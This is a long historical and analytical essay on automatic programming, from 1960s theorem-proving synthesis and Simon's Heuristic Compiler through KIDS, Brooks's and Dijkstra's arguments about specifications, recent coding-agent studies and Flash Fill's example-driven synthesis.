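Charles Rich and Richard Waters worked on the Programmer's Apprentice, a project at MIT. Their *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992) explains that the search for a proof grows exponentially because a prover can apply its rules in many ways at every step.

Suppose a prover has ten choices at each step and can try a million sequences a second. A five-step proof takes at most a tenth of a second, but a 15-step proof could take more than 30 years. A strategy that left only three choices at each step would cut the 15-step search to about 14 seconds, but a 30-step proof could still take more than six years.

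Larger programs need longer proofs and more background facts, and each fact adds choices. Green noticed that QA3 tried to use facts for the wrong purposes and generated useless statements. Manna and Waldinger proposed a rule to prevent some of this waste. In one of their examples, a prover can combine a fact and a goal in four ways, three of which are useless, and the rule forbids those three. The rule reduces the choices at each step, but the search still grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

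Deductive systems therefore usually asked the user for advice on the proof. Rich and Waters remarked that people who want to avoid programming probably want to avoid theorem proving too.

Theorem provers also did not select for efficient programs. The function that Green wanted from QA3 sorts a list by inserting one element at a time, which can take about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 elements. A good sorting method satisfies the same specification with about 10,000.

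*Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a research proposal on SRI's website, described earlier results as disappointing and partly blamed weak theorem provers, but still said it seemed inevitable that computers would eventually design algorithms. Because "eventually" sets no date, the forecast cannot be scored.

### Simon's Heuristic Compiler

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had tried another approach in 1961, treating programming as problem solving. His Heuristic Compiler compared the current routine with the desired one, looked up an operation that would reduce the difference, applied it and repeated the process.

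Shrager, Pitman and Golec transcribed a 1961 printout of the program and ran it on a modern computer, as described in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026). Claude Code, an AI coding agent, did most of the repair work under their direction. They reproduced the code Simon published in 1963, so their account of the program draws on its behaviour as well as his description.

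One part of the Heuristic Compiler started from a description of the computer's memory before and after the routine ran. This part knew exactly two operators. LOAD put a symbol into a transfer cell, and REPLACE moved it from there into a named cell. One of Simon's examples was a routine that sets a signal to "minus":

1. The signal cell holds some symbol and should hold "minus", so the difference is a replacement.
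2. REPLACE can make that change, but only if "minus" is already in the transfer cell.
3. LOAD can put it there.
4. The finished routine is therefore LOAD followed by REPLACE.

Another part started from a phrase such as "insert at the end of the value list", looked for an existing routine that did the same kind of thing, and adapted it to the new data. If there was no such routine, it failed.

The Heuristic Compiler did not backtrack to try alternatives to its earlier choices, so it failed when Shrager and colleagues first ran the "minus" example. Their listing described the routine in both ways, and the program always tried the phrase first. When it found nothing to adapt, it gave up, although its other method would have worked. They got Simon's published result only after they deleted the phrase.

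Simon made modest claims for the program, though he was much bolder about the future of programmers' jobs. In his 1963 paper he said its methods were interesting for what they taught about programming, and did not claim that they were a practical way to build compilers. In a 1984 talk he called systems of this kind "almost toy systems".

### Rules and transformations

Later researchers gave their systems far more knowledge. Green moved from proofs to stored rules, and in the 1970s his group at Stanford built PSI, which consisted of several cooperating "expert" programs. David Barstow wrote its coding expert, PECOS, which contained about 400 rules. One rule might be that a program can store a collection as a linked list, and another that it can sort by repeatedly inserting elements. Several rules often applied at once, so the user or a separate program that estimated efficiency chose among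 them.

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California worked on an earlier stage, getting the specification from the customer. *Domain-Independent Automatic Programming* (Balzer, Greenfeld and colleagues, 1974) described a planned system that would learn about a customer's field by asking questions and then turn an incomplete description of the task into a precise one. The paper said that a client should "ultimately" be able to negotiate with a computer much as he did with a programmer. The system was then in early design and implementation.

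ISI then concentrated on transformations, rules that replace one piece of a program with an equivalent piece. Rich and Waters give an example that computes the value of an octal (base 8) number. For the digits 1, 2 and 4, the first version follows the definition:

1 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 4 × 1 = 84

A direct translation builds a list of the three products in one loop and adds them up in another. One transformation merges the loops, and another applies Horner's rule, which avoids computing powers of 8. The resulting program starts from 0 and, for each digit, multiplies the running total by 8 and adds the digit, giving 1, then 10, then 84.

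The example covers a single statement, yet it needs nine different transformations, some more than once. The order also matters, because moving the count of digits out of the loop, an apparently sensible step, would have prevented the system from applying Horner's rule later. Many other transformations apply almost anywhere, so the system can keep making pointless changes. Rich and Waters concluded that this was essentially the same control problem as in theorem proving. They reported that systems that relied on the user's advice had not left the laboratory, while compilers already used restricted sets of transformations.

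### The Programmer's Apprentice

The Programmer's Apprentice project began at MIT in the mid-1970s. Its researchers expected matching an expert programmer to take a long time, so they set out to build an assistant that would handle routine details and leave the design decisions to the programmer.

Rich and Waters later explained this choice by saying that people had hoped automatic programming would serve users who could not program, work in any field and need no human help. They argued that no system could do all three, because understanding a brief request requires expertise in the user's field, and no machine had expertise in every field. Each practical approach gave up one of the three. Higher-level languages still required users who could program, program generators worked only in particular fields, and the Apprentice needed human help.

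KBEmacs, the Apprentice's working editor of the mid-1980s, contained what the team called clichés. These were standard programming patterns with gaps to fill. A user could write a square-root program with seven commands, which went roughly as follows:

1. Clear the database.
2. Define a program MYSQRT that takes a number.
3. Use the "successive approximation" cliché, which keeps improving a guess until it is good enough.
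4. Start with a guess of 1.
5. Improve the guess by averaging it with the number divided by the guess.
6. Stop when the square of the guess is almost equal to the number.
7. Define "almost" as a difference of less than 0.0001.

For the number 2, the program's guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, then it stops. KBEmacs wrote the loop, the variable and the stopping test, but the user chose the method, including the formula in step 5 that makes it work.

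Shrager and colleagues replayed this sequence and a variant from a 1984 test, and KBEmacs generated the same code as it had then. The original printout shows that three of the test's six sequences worked and three failed. The team has replayed only this one.

According to Waters, KBEmacs knew "only a few dozen" clichés, and a practical tool would need many hundreds. More than half of the effort had gone into translating between program text and KBEmacs's internal diagrams. The team had learned most of what it could from KBEmacs, so it stopped developing the editor and turned to tools for requirements and design.

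Shrager and colleagues conclude that neither Simon nor the Apprentice team solved how to acquire programming knowledge on a large scale. They loosely describe today's language models as one answer, since a model learns an enormous library of patterns from existing code, though the library is hard to inspect.

### What the researchers forecast

Some of the same people made much larger promises to their sponsors. Green, Rich and Robert Balzer of ISI, with two others, wrote a plan for the US Air Force, *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham and colleagues, 1983). They complained that better languages and management had only about doubled software productivity while hardware had improved a thousandfold. They blamed the practice of maintaining a program by changing its finished code, without any record of the reasons behind that code.

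The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant (KBSA) would record every decision. To change a program, people would edit its specification and the assistant would replay the recorded transformations, with slight changes, to produce new code. Its proposers had in mind programs of more than a million instructions and said it would "dramatically improve" productivity and reliability. A later description of the programme, *A knowledge-based approach to software development*, promised improvements of "orders of magnitude".

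In the octal example, replaying would fail if a user asked for the program to stop and report an error when the number grows too large. The transformation for Horner's rule does not apply to a loop that might stop early, so the recorded sequence would fail at that step and someone would have to find another sequence.

Chase and Reubenstein reviewed the first phase in *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future*, published by the Air Force's research laboratory in 1992. They found prototypes of most of the planned parts, but not of those for testing and documentation. The design for a common framework had little effect on the rest of the programme, and its developers had not yet agreed on a specification language. ISI's language, GIST, was expressive but not fully executable, although the plan had called for specifications that could run as prototypes. Carozzoni, in *The Knowledge-Based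 Software Assistant*, contrasted KBSA with CASE and called KBSA a "radical departure" from existing practice. But KBSA also had to join separately developed tools, which had already been difficult for CASE suppliers.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers for logical inference. The project also planned intelligent programming systems that would take over much of the work of writing software. By 1992 it had built prototype machines that could perform more than 100 million logical inferences a second, the lower end of its target. The machines found few commercial users, and the programming systems did not materialise.

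Faster machines could not have solved the problem of search. With ten choices at each step, a computer 1,000 times faster can find proofs only three steps longer in the same time.

By 1985, in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer was more cautious. He argued that a system needed more than a compiler. It also had to obtain the specification, help people check that it matched their intent, and let them guide its translation to a level a compiler could handle. ISI's 1974 plan had assigned much more of this work to the machine.

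In his 1992 article *Software Engineering in the Twenty-First Century*, Michael Lowry, a NASA researcher who later worked on the Amphion synthesis system, predicted a large market for knowledge-based software engineering at the turn of the century. He expected software engineers to deliver program generators instead of finished programs, and users to describe what they wanted in the terms of their own field.

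| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISI (1974): clients will negotiate with computers as with programmers | Unscoreable | It says only "ultimately" |
| Fifth Generation (1982): machines that perform at least 100 million inferences a second | Met | Prototypes reached this speed by 1992 |
| Fifth Generation (1982): systems that take over much of programming | Missed | The project ended without them |
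| KBSA (1983): prototypes of the separate parts in the first phase | Partly met | Two parts had none |
| KBSA (1983): a complete assistant for very large programs | Missed | The Air Force never put one into general use |
| Lowry (1992): a large market around 2000 | Missed | Companies mostly bought packages and conventional tools |
| Lowry (1992): engineers will deliver generators in the next century | Still open | This has happened only in some narrow fields |

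Rich and Waters made some of the period's most accurate predictions. They expected that users of automatic programming systems would still have to write, debug and maintain whatever they gave the machine, as spreadsheet users did. They also expected people to use most of the productivity gain to build larger systems. They predicted that automatic programming systems would be more like vacuum cleaners, which save a lot of work but need someone to push them, than like self-cleaning ovens.

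### KIDS and its schedulers

The strongest results came from the Kestrel Interactive Development System (KIDS), developed by Douglas Smith at the Kestrel Institute, which had written the KBSA plan. Chase and Reubenstein thought KIDS had met the first-phase goals for program development, but only for combinatorial algorithms, which search through many possible arrangements, as in scheduling.

KIDS combined both approaches. It stored general designs for algorithms, such as dividing a problem into smaller ones or searching systematically through partial solutions, and used a theorem prover to fit a design to the problem. The design fixed the program's overall structure, so the prover had to fill in only smaller pieces, and its proofs stayed short.

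For a scheduler that assigns cargo to aircraft, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The user defines the objects involved, such as cargoes, aircraft and trips, and writes down the laws they obey.
2. The user specifies a valid schedule. Every cargo must travel between its earliest and latest departure times, and no aircraft may exceed its capacity.
3. The user chooses a design from a menu, in this case a systematic search.
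4. KIDS derives tests that reject hopeless partial schedules early.
5. The user selects optimisations and ways of storing the data, and KIDS applies them.

The derived tests in step 4 account for much of the speed. If an aircraft's first trip cannot leave before hour 4 and a round trip takes 10 hours, its second trip cannot leave before hour 14. If a cargo on that second trip must leave by hour 12, the scheduler can reject the plan without trying any arrangement of the remaining cargoes.

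In the early 1990s Smith and his colleagues used KIDS to derive schedulers for US military transport. They reported that one scheduler could plan about 10,000 movements in roughly a minute, while systems in use took hours. They made these measurements themselves, and part of the gain may have come from a better method that a skilled programmer could have coded by hand. The test used realistic military plans, a much harder case than sorting two numbers or computing a square root.

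KIDS needed an expert at nearly every stage. The user had to know enough logic to write the laws in a form the prover could use, and enough about algorithms to choose a suitable design and decide which expressions to optimise. The researchers who derived the transport schedulers had also built KIDS.

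## The specification problem

KIDS could derive a fast scheduler only after its user had written down the laws of the transport problem. Users of earlier tools also had to supply something precise, such as a formula for FORTRAN, a query for a 4GL or a consistent diagram for a CASE tool. Critics of automatic programming saw this as a general limit. They argued that even when a machine turns a specification into code, people still have to decide and state what the program should do, and that this work does not shrink as much as the coding does.

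Suppose people spend 40 hours of a project deciding and stating what they want, and 60 hours writing and checking code. A tool that made both parts ten times faster would cut the project from 100 hours to 10. If the critics are right, the tool might cut the coding to 6 hours but the deciding only to 35, so the project would still take 41 hours.

### Length, incompleteness and inseparability

Critics have defended this limit with three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

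The length claim is that a specification precise enough to determine a program must be about as long as the program. *The Next Turn of the Spiral*, a recent essay on AI-written software, derives a version of this claim from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's 1956 law that a system must be at least as complex as any system it regulates. Rich and Waters specified their octal-number function in several notations, which allows a small test. Their logical specification is about as long as their 17-line Pascal program, and they admit it is far from obvious that the specification describes the right value.

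Their English description takes only two sentences, partly because the reader already knows what an octal number is and partly because it omits details such as whether the number may have a sign and what to do if it is too large for the computer. The length claim therefore holds for the logical version of this example but is false in general. A sorting generator, for instance, needs only a few parameters from its user to write a long program.

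The incompleteness claim is that users cannot write a full specification because they do not yet know what they want. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on the limits of software productivity, Brooks (1986) wrote that clients usually do not know which questions they must answer. He argued that even the request to make a new system work like the old manual one is too simple, because clients never want exactly that.

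The inseparability claim is that nobody can finish a specification before implementation begins. Swartout and Balzer (1982) gave two reasons in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*. First, technical limits may force a change to the specification. For example, if a programmer stores a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed) in an array of fixed size, someone must decide what happens when the array is full. Second, implementation may reveal a possible improvement. If the programmer of a text editor reuses an existing pattern-matching routine for the search command, the editor can offer wildcard searches that nobody had asked for.

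### Sorting a list

Sorting is among the easiest tasks to describe, yet a short description of it allows many wrong programs. If the specification requires only that no item in the output be greater than the one after it, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no items to be out of order.

Each row of the table adds one requirement for sorting a company's file of orders by customer number. The program in the right-hand column meets that requirement and all those above it.

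| Requirement | A program that meets it but is still wrong |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | It returns an empty list |
| Every customer number in the input appears in the output, and no others do | It keeps one order per customer and drops the rest |
| The output contains exactly the same orders as the input | It shuffles each customer's orders, which had been in date order |
| Orders with the same customer number keep their original sequence | It runs out of memory on a large file |
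| It uses no more than a stated amount of memory | It crashes on an order that has no customer number |

The last two gaps affect requirements that seemed settled. A simple merge sort keeps ties in their original order but needs extra memory about as large as the list. Heapsort needs almost none but can reorder ties. If memory is limited, the company may have to choose between a slower method and giving up the date order, and it learns this only when someone considers how to do the sorting. If the company decides to drop orders that have no customer number, the output no longer contains exactly the same orders as the input, so someone has to rewrite the third requirement too.

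The finished specification is longer than many sorting programs. But most of the added requirements are the same for every company, so a library's designers can settle them once.

### A payroll rule

Payroll rules have gaps that better logic cannot close. Suppose an employer's rule is "pay time and a half for hours over 40 in a week", and an employee works 38 hours and also has 8 hours of paid holiday. The rule doesn't specify whether the holiday hours count toward the 40.

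- If only hours worked count towards the 40, she earns 46 × $20 = $920.
- If the holiday counts too, she earns 40 × $20 + 6 × $30 = $980.

Both readings are consistent, and a theorem prover could verify a program for either. Which one is correct depends on a union agreement, the law or what the payroll office has always done, and perhaps nobody has decided. Hopper made the same point about gross pay in 1955.

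Brooks called such complexity arbitrary because people and institutions create it and no underlying principle explains it. He also pointed out that verification shows only that a program meets its specification, so a verified program could still pay the employee the wrong amount.

### The cocktail-party description

Rich and Waters summed up the popular hope for automatic programming in what they called the "cocktail party" description, first published in 1988. It begins, "There will be no more programming." In it, a user who knows only her own field writes a brief requirement, and a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program, in any field and with no human help. Rich and Waters identified six myths in this description.

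| Myth | Their answer |
|---|---|
| The system does not need to know the user's field | Nobody can describe a task briefly to a listener who does not know the field |
| One system can serve end users, work in every field and need no help | Each practical approach gives up one of these features |
| Requirements can be complete | Requirements are only approximations |
| Programming is a serial process | Users and programmers go back and forth, and users change their minds |
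| There will be no more programming | End users will become programmers, as spreadsheet users did |
| There will be no more large programming projects | People will use the savings to build larger systems |

They illustrated the first myth with a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager with a basic knowledge of accounting writes a vague request. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement, a systems analyst turns that into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Knowledge of accounting matters less at each step and knowledge of programming matters more, but nobody who knows only accounting ever hands over to somebody who knows only programming.

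Rich and Waters illustrated the third myth with a cash machine. It is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and receives money. A complete requirement would also describe every screen, the response time, how the password file is protected against fraud by bank staff, and how to handle every error caused by the customer, the machine, the central computer or the communication lines. Rich and Waters compared requirements to legal contracts, which work only if both sides make an effort in good faith. An automatic programmer would likewise have to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out, and explain them so that the user could correct them.

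They imagined how this would work for the octal function. The system would point out that the computer's largest integer is 32,767 and let the user decide what should happen to larger numbers. If the user later asked for the function to accept a minus sign, the system would warn that −1, the code for invalid input, could now also be a valid answer. No system of the time could hold this conversation in ordinary language, but the example softens the incompleteness claim, because a user who has overlooked a problem can often settle it quickly once someone points it out.

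### Dijkstra's case against programming in English

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programming would not be easy even if machines understood ordinary language. In a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he attacked the assumption that people and machines divide a fixed amount of work, so that the more the machine does, the less the person has to do. Communication between them is also work, and a badly chosen interface can create more work for both.

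Dijkstra took his evidence from the history of mathematics. Greek mathematics stopped advancing, he wrote, because it remained verbal and pictorial, and modern mathematics became possible only with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude much nonsense. He argued that what people call the naturalness of their native language is the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

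Suppose a manager asks for "customers in Ohio and Texas". Nearly everyone understands that she wants customers from either state. A programmer who copies her "and" into a query, `state = 'Ohio' AND state = 'Texas'`, gets an empty list, because each customer's record has only one state, and the mistake is obvious. But if she asks for "customers in Ohio and Texas who have ordered this year", she may mean the date condition to apply to both states or only to Texas. A system that guesses wrong returns a plausible list, so the mistake is harder to notice.

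The historical argument is weaker than the argument about ambiguity, since many things besides notation affected the progress of Greek mathematics. Dijkstra also predicted that natural-language programming would fail, and guessed that the machines for it would be as hard to build as to use. Language models now routinely turn English requests into working programs, so the prediction was too strong. But the models write code in a formal language, which keeps the benefit Dijkstra valued as long as a person or a test checks the code.

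### Brooks's arithmetic

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. The essential ones lie in designing and testing the concepts, meaning the data, the rules and how they interact. The accidental ones come from expressing those concepts in a programming language and fitting them to a machine. He wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it."

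He applied the limit on savings from the first section to a tool that eliminates accidental work. Such a tool would make a project twice as fast if accidental work was half of the effort, and ten times as fast only if it was nine-tenths. Brooks did not believe the share was that high, so he forecast that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

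The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on its premises, one of which is that people can separate essential from accidental work. The sorting example shows that this is sometimes difficult, because a memory limit looks like an accident of the machine but can determine whether the user gets her orders in date sequence. Swartout and Balzer's point therefore makes the boundary less clear, and a tool that reduces the work of implementation could also make some design decisions easier.

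Another premise is that accidental work was under nine-tenths of the total in 1986. Brooks believed this but gave no measurements. In the 1950s, Hopper put coding and debugging at 15% of preparation time, while IBM put them at more than three-quarters of elapsed time. Both figures predate FORTRAN, and Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold productivity gain, so the accidental share in 1986 was probably well below nine-tenths.

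The most disputable premise is that no tool would do much of the essential work. Brooks himself described an exception. In 1960 a company that had paid $2 million for a computer could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program written to its own rules. In the 1980s a company that bought a $50,000 computer could not, so it bought a packaged program and changed its payroll procedures to fit. The company largely avoided writing a payroll specification because it accepted the one built into the package.

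His forecast covers the years to 1996, and by the standards of the first section it was met. The best-documented gain from a single tool in that period, at First Boston, was a factor of two to five. His forecast did better than Dijkstra's. In the early 1970s, *The Humble Programmer* suggested that well before the decade ended, programmers might build the most demanding systems of the day with a few percent of the labour. By the same arithmetic, a reduction to 3% requires 97% of the work to be avoidable. In 1983 the KBSA planners still complained that productivity had only about doubled.

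David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, replied in *Biting the silver bullet* (1992). He agreed with most of Brooks's specific points but was more hopeful about developments too new or immature for Brooks to have considered.

### Background knowledge, prototypes and examples

People who think the specification problem is solvable usually start from shared knowledge. A colleague asked to "sort the orders" knows not to return an empty list, and software can embody some of the same knowledge. Python's built-in `sorted` function keeps ties in their original order and stops with an error if it has to compare a number with a missing value, so programmers get sensible answers to two of the questions in the table without asking them. The length claim therefore fails for common tasks. Shared knowledge helps less with the payroll rule, because it does not include one employer's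 union agreement, although a system that could read the agreement might find the answer.

Another remedy is to build something quickly and let users react to it. Brooks recommended this because he thought clients could not specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, and he saw rapid prototyping as one of the few methods that addressed the essential work. Fast prototyping does not refute the claim that specifications are incomplete, but it makes the incompleteness less of a problem, because a user who can see a new version in minutes can discover her requirements gradually.

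Prototyping and formal specification had both produced good software. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that both worked because the implementation was the second time the developers thought carefully about the problem. If so, a prototype written by a machine may help less than one written by people, unless the users think hard about what they see.

Examples and tests could also replace formal statements. Rich and Waters listed six examples for the octal function, including "132 " giving 90 and "2.6 " giving −1. A program that stored those six answers in a table and returned −1 for everything else would pass all six. More examples would rule out that program but not every other wrong one, and they would have to cover plus signs, leading zeros, letters and numbers separated by blanks. A system with enough background knowledge can guess the general rule from a few examples, but it then depends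 on the same shared knowledge as before.

### Coding agents and incomplete requests

Researchers have tested these arguments directly with AI coding agents, which read and edit a project's files and run programs. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 well-described problems from real software projects and had a language model shorten the descriptions, removing details such as error messages. Agents then worked from the full description, from the short one alone, or from the short one with the option to question a simulated user who had the full description.

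Asking questions improved results by up to 74% over the short text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, the best result on this measure. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. This weakens the length claim, since a brief request and a few answers replaced most of a detailed specification. It does not test the incompleteness claim, because the simulated user had all the missing information. The agents rarely asked anything unless prompted, and Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing even when told that questions were critical to success. These models are now more than a year old.

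Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied users who do not know what they need. In 100 recorded sessions between users and agents, 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project, while the other 48% had to come from the user or from outside the project. This weakens the incompleteness claim by about half, since users need not think of requirements that the agent can find.

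Current agents find few of the requirements they could infer. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the first instruction covered at most two of five requirements and the project contained evidence for the rest. In one task, customers' payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry charges customers twice. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these instructions than with full specifications. Feedback on up to four attempts did not close the gap, which suggests that quick prototypes help less when the agent repairs only the fault the user reports. The researchers deliberately left requirements out of the instructions, so the drop does not indicate how often agents fail in ordinary work.

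Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much people gain by writing specifications themselves. They asked 72 people trained in software requirements to write a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o, an older model. One task was to suggest free times for a meeting. A third of the participants started without a written specification. Another third filled in a light template covering goals, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria, and their programs failed 8.7% fewer hidden tests. The rest also listed forbidden behaviour, unusual cases, rules for ties and conditions that must always hold, and their programs failed 47.2% fewer. Participants who did not specify these details overestimated how many tests their programs would pass by about 23 percentage points.

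This result supports the broader claim that deciding the details remains useful work. But some hidden tests relied on plausible rules that the task description did not mention, so part of the gain may come from participants who guessed the same rules. Longer descriptions also do not always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 47 programming problems on which vaguer wording consistently led models to write better code. The paper selected these problems because of that improvement, so they do not show how common the effect is, but they count against the idea that every added detail gives a user more control.

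Most research on agents' clarifying questions concerns single functions or repairs to existing projects, where the surrounding code offers clues. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that build a whole project from scratch. A missing requirement can then affect the overall structure, the choice of dependencies and even the tests, and the agent has no existing code to infer it from.

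## Where program synthesis worked before neural networks

Rich and Waters showed that six examples were too few to define even a small function on octal numbers. About 20 years later, Microsoft shipped a spreadsheet feature that wrote programs from one or two examples. That feature and several less famous tools succeeded because their makers concentrated on one narrow kind of program instead of general programming. Each tool also had a small language of possible programs, a fast way to check a candidate, and a user who could judge the result.

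The size of the language matters because possible programs, like possible proofs, multiply with each added step. With 20 operations to choose from at each step, there are about 10 trillion (20^10) programs of ten steps.

| Steps | Possible programs | Time to try them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 64 million | About a minute |
| 10 | About 10 trillion | About four months |
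| 15 | About 33 billion billion | About a million years |

The check has to be fast because a search tool may test millions of candidate programs. The check often covers only a few inputs, so a wrong program can pass, and then the user has to notice the mistake.

### Flash Fill's language

Flash Fill, introduced in Excel 2013, completes a column after the user has typed an entry or two. Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher who worked on program synthesis, invented it. Gantenbein's article for Microsoft's news service, *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, traces the idea to a flight in December 2009. A businesswoman in the next seat asked Gulwani how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names, and he admitted that he knew almost nothing about Excel.

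Gulwani then studied Excel help forums, where users mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. An expert would reply with a formula, the user would find a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days. He wanted software to do the expert's part.

Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, defined a small language for these jobs. A program in this language joins pieces of text, and each piece is one of the following:

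- fixed text, such as a comma
- a part of the input between two positions
- a loop that repeats another expression, moving to the next match each time, until nothing is left to match

A program can specify a position by counting characters from either end of the input or by a pattern, such as "where the second run of digits begins". It can also test the input to choose between several recipes. For example, one program puts phone numbers into a standard format and adds the area code 425 to those with only two groups of digits.

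Gulwani kept the patterns simple. They cannot contain alternatives such as "a digit or a comma", because allowing these would prevent the tool from listing all the matching patterns efficiently.

### From full names to initials

Suppose a user has a column of full names and wants initials, so she types PS next to Peter Smith. Flash Fill considers every way to divide the output, in this case into P and S or left whole as PS, and lists the expressions that produce each piece. The table shows ten of these expressions and what each would give for another name in the column, Mary Ann Jones.

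| Piece | Expression | Result for Mary Ann Jones |
|---|---|---|
| P | The fixed text "P" | P |
| P | The first capital | M |
| P | The first character | M |
| P | The second capital from the end | A |
| S | The fixed text "S" | S |
| S | The second capital | A |
| S | The last capital | J |
| S | The seventh character | n |
| PS | The fixed text "PS" | PS |
| PS | Each capital in turn | MAJ |

Any expression for P can be combined with any expression for S, so these ten expressions represent 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 programs. Flash Fill stores the expressions in a graph. Each position in the output is a node, each piece is a link between two nodes, and each path from start to finish stands for a group of programs. This saves much more space as the output gets longer. The 12-character phone number 425-706-7709 can be divided in 2,048 ways but has only 78 possible pieces.

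To a person, PS for Peter Smith could sensibly mean either the first and last initials or all the initials. Both rules fit the example, so the tool has to choose between them without enough information. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) reports that its tool learned to take each capital in turn after seeing a single example, "Association of Computing Machinery" and ACM. The tool would therefore probably write MAJ for Mary Ann Jones.

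If the user wants only the first and last initials, she replaces MAJ with MJ, which becomes the second example. The tool lists the expressions for M, J and MJ in the same way and intersects the two graphs, keeping only expressions that appear in both. This eliminates the fixed texts, the second capital, the seventh character and the loop. Two programs from the table remain. One starts with the first capital and the other with the first character, and both end with the last capital.

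Gulwani's ranking puts patterns above fixed positions, so the tool chooses the program that takes the first capital. For a name typed as "mary Jones", that program gives JJ, while the one that takes the first character gives mJ. The prototype runs all the remaining programs on every row and highlights the rows where their answers differ, so the user does not have to check the whole column.

When no single recipe fits all the examples, the tool sorts them into groups, finds a recipe for each group and looks for a pattern in the input that tells the groups apart. If it finds no such pattern, it checks whether one example might contain a typing error. In one test, a user had typed "Kimberley" for "Kimberly", and the tool flagged the mistake.

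### Ranking and results

Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. It took less than a tenth of a second on average. Users usually needed one round of examples and never more than four. The prototype could not do tasks that depended on meaning, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

The count of rounds understated how many examples the system needed, because a user could supply several in one round. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) counted examples instead, on 175 tasks with five available for each. The hand-written ranking of 2011 needed 4.17 examples on average. In one test on 123 tasks, it solved none from a single example and used all five on 72 of them. Gulwani had called his 2011 system "deployment ready", which was true of its speed but not of its ranking. According to *Learning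 to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017), Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from one example.

The ranking was difficult because a sensible rule for one task can fail on another. If a user turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be fixed text, although the tool could also copy it from the name. If she turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the "M" should come from the name. A rule that treats single letters as fixed text would therefore handle the first task correctly but not the second.

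Singh and Gulwani therefore gave each expression a score, a weighted sum of features such as the length of the piece and how often people use the pattern. They used machine learning, without a neural network, to adjust the weights on sample tasks until a correct program usually scored above all the incorrect ones. The average number of examples needed fell to 1.48, and the tool solved 91 of the 123 tasks from one example. It took about 29% longer, which was only 20 milliseconds.

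Even good ranking leaves some mistakes. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* describes a test in which a later Microsoft system was given the example of "Rebecca" becoming "Dr. Rebecca". It then turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver", because it had taken the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of the name. Users can spot this error by looking at the column, without understanding the program.

### Tools for programmers

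Several tools for programmers or scientists met the same conditions. The oldest are parser generators. A parser works out the structure of a program's text, which is one of a compiler's first jobs. Stephen Johnson wrote the best-known generator, Yacc, at Bell Labs in the early 1970s. Its user supplies a grammar, a list of rules such as "a sum is a sum plus a product, or just a product". Yacc turns the grammar into a table that determines, at each symbol, whether the parser reads on or groups what it has already read. For 2 + 3 × 4, the parser reads on at the multiplication sign instead of adding 2 and 3. The standard textbook grammar for arithmetic with addition, multiplication and brackets has six rules, and its table has 12 states.

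Yacc builds its parsing tables by a direct method that computer scientists had already worked out, so it does not search. If two rules conflict, Yacc reports the problem before anyone runs the parser. The compiler writer still has to choose the grammar and write the code that acts on each construct.

Superoptimisers, by contrast, rely on brute force. In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that finds the shortest sequence of machine instructions for a given function by trying all the possibilities. A quick test on a few inputs eliminates nearly all the wrong sequences, which makes the search practical. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, explains the method with Massalin's example of finding the sign of a number, which takes only three instructions:

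1. Set a second register to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise.
2. Negate the number. This sets a flag to 1 unless the number was 0.
3. Add the second register to itself, plus the flag.

A negative number gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, a positive number gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and zero gives 0. The program needs no comparisons or jumps. Passing the quick test does not prove that a sequence is correct, but a person can check three instructions by hand.

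Longer sequences soon become impractical. Warren (2008) says in *A Hacker's Assistant* that his superoptimiser, Aha!, can handle only four instructions on most machines. An instruction also names the registers or constants it works on, so there are usually far more than 20 choices at each step. With 1,000 choices at each step, there are a trillion sequences of four instructions.

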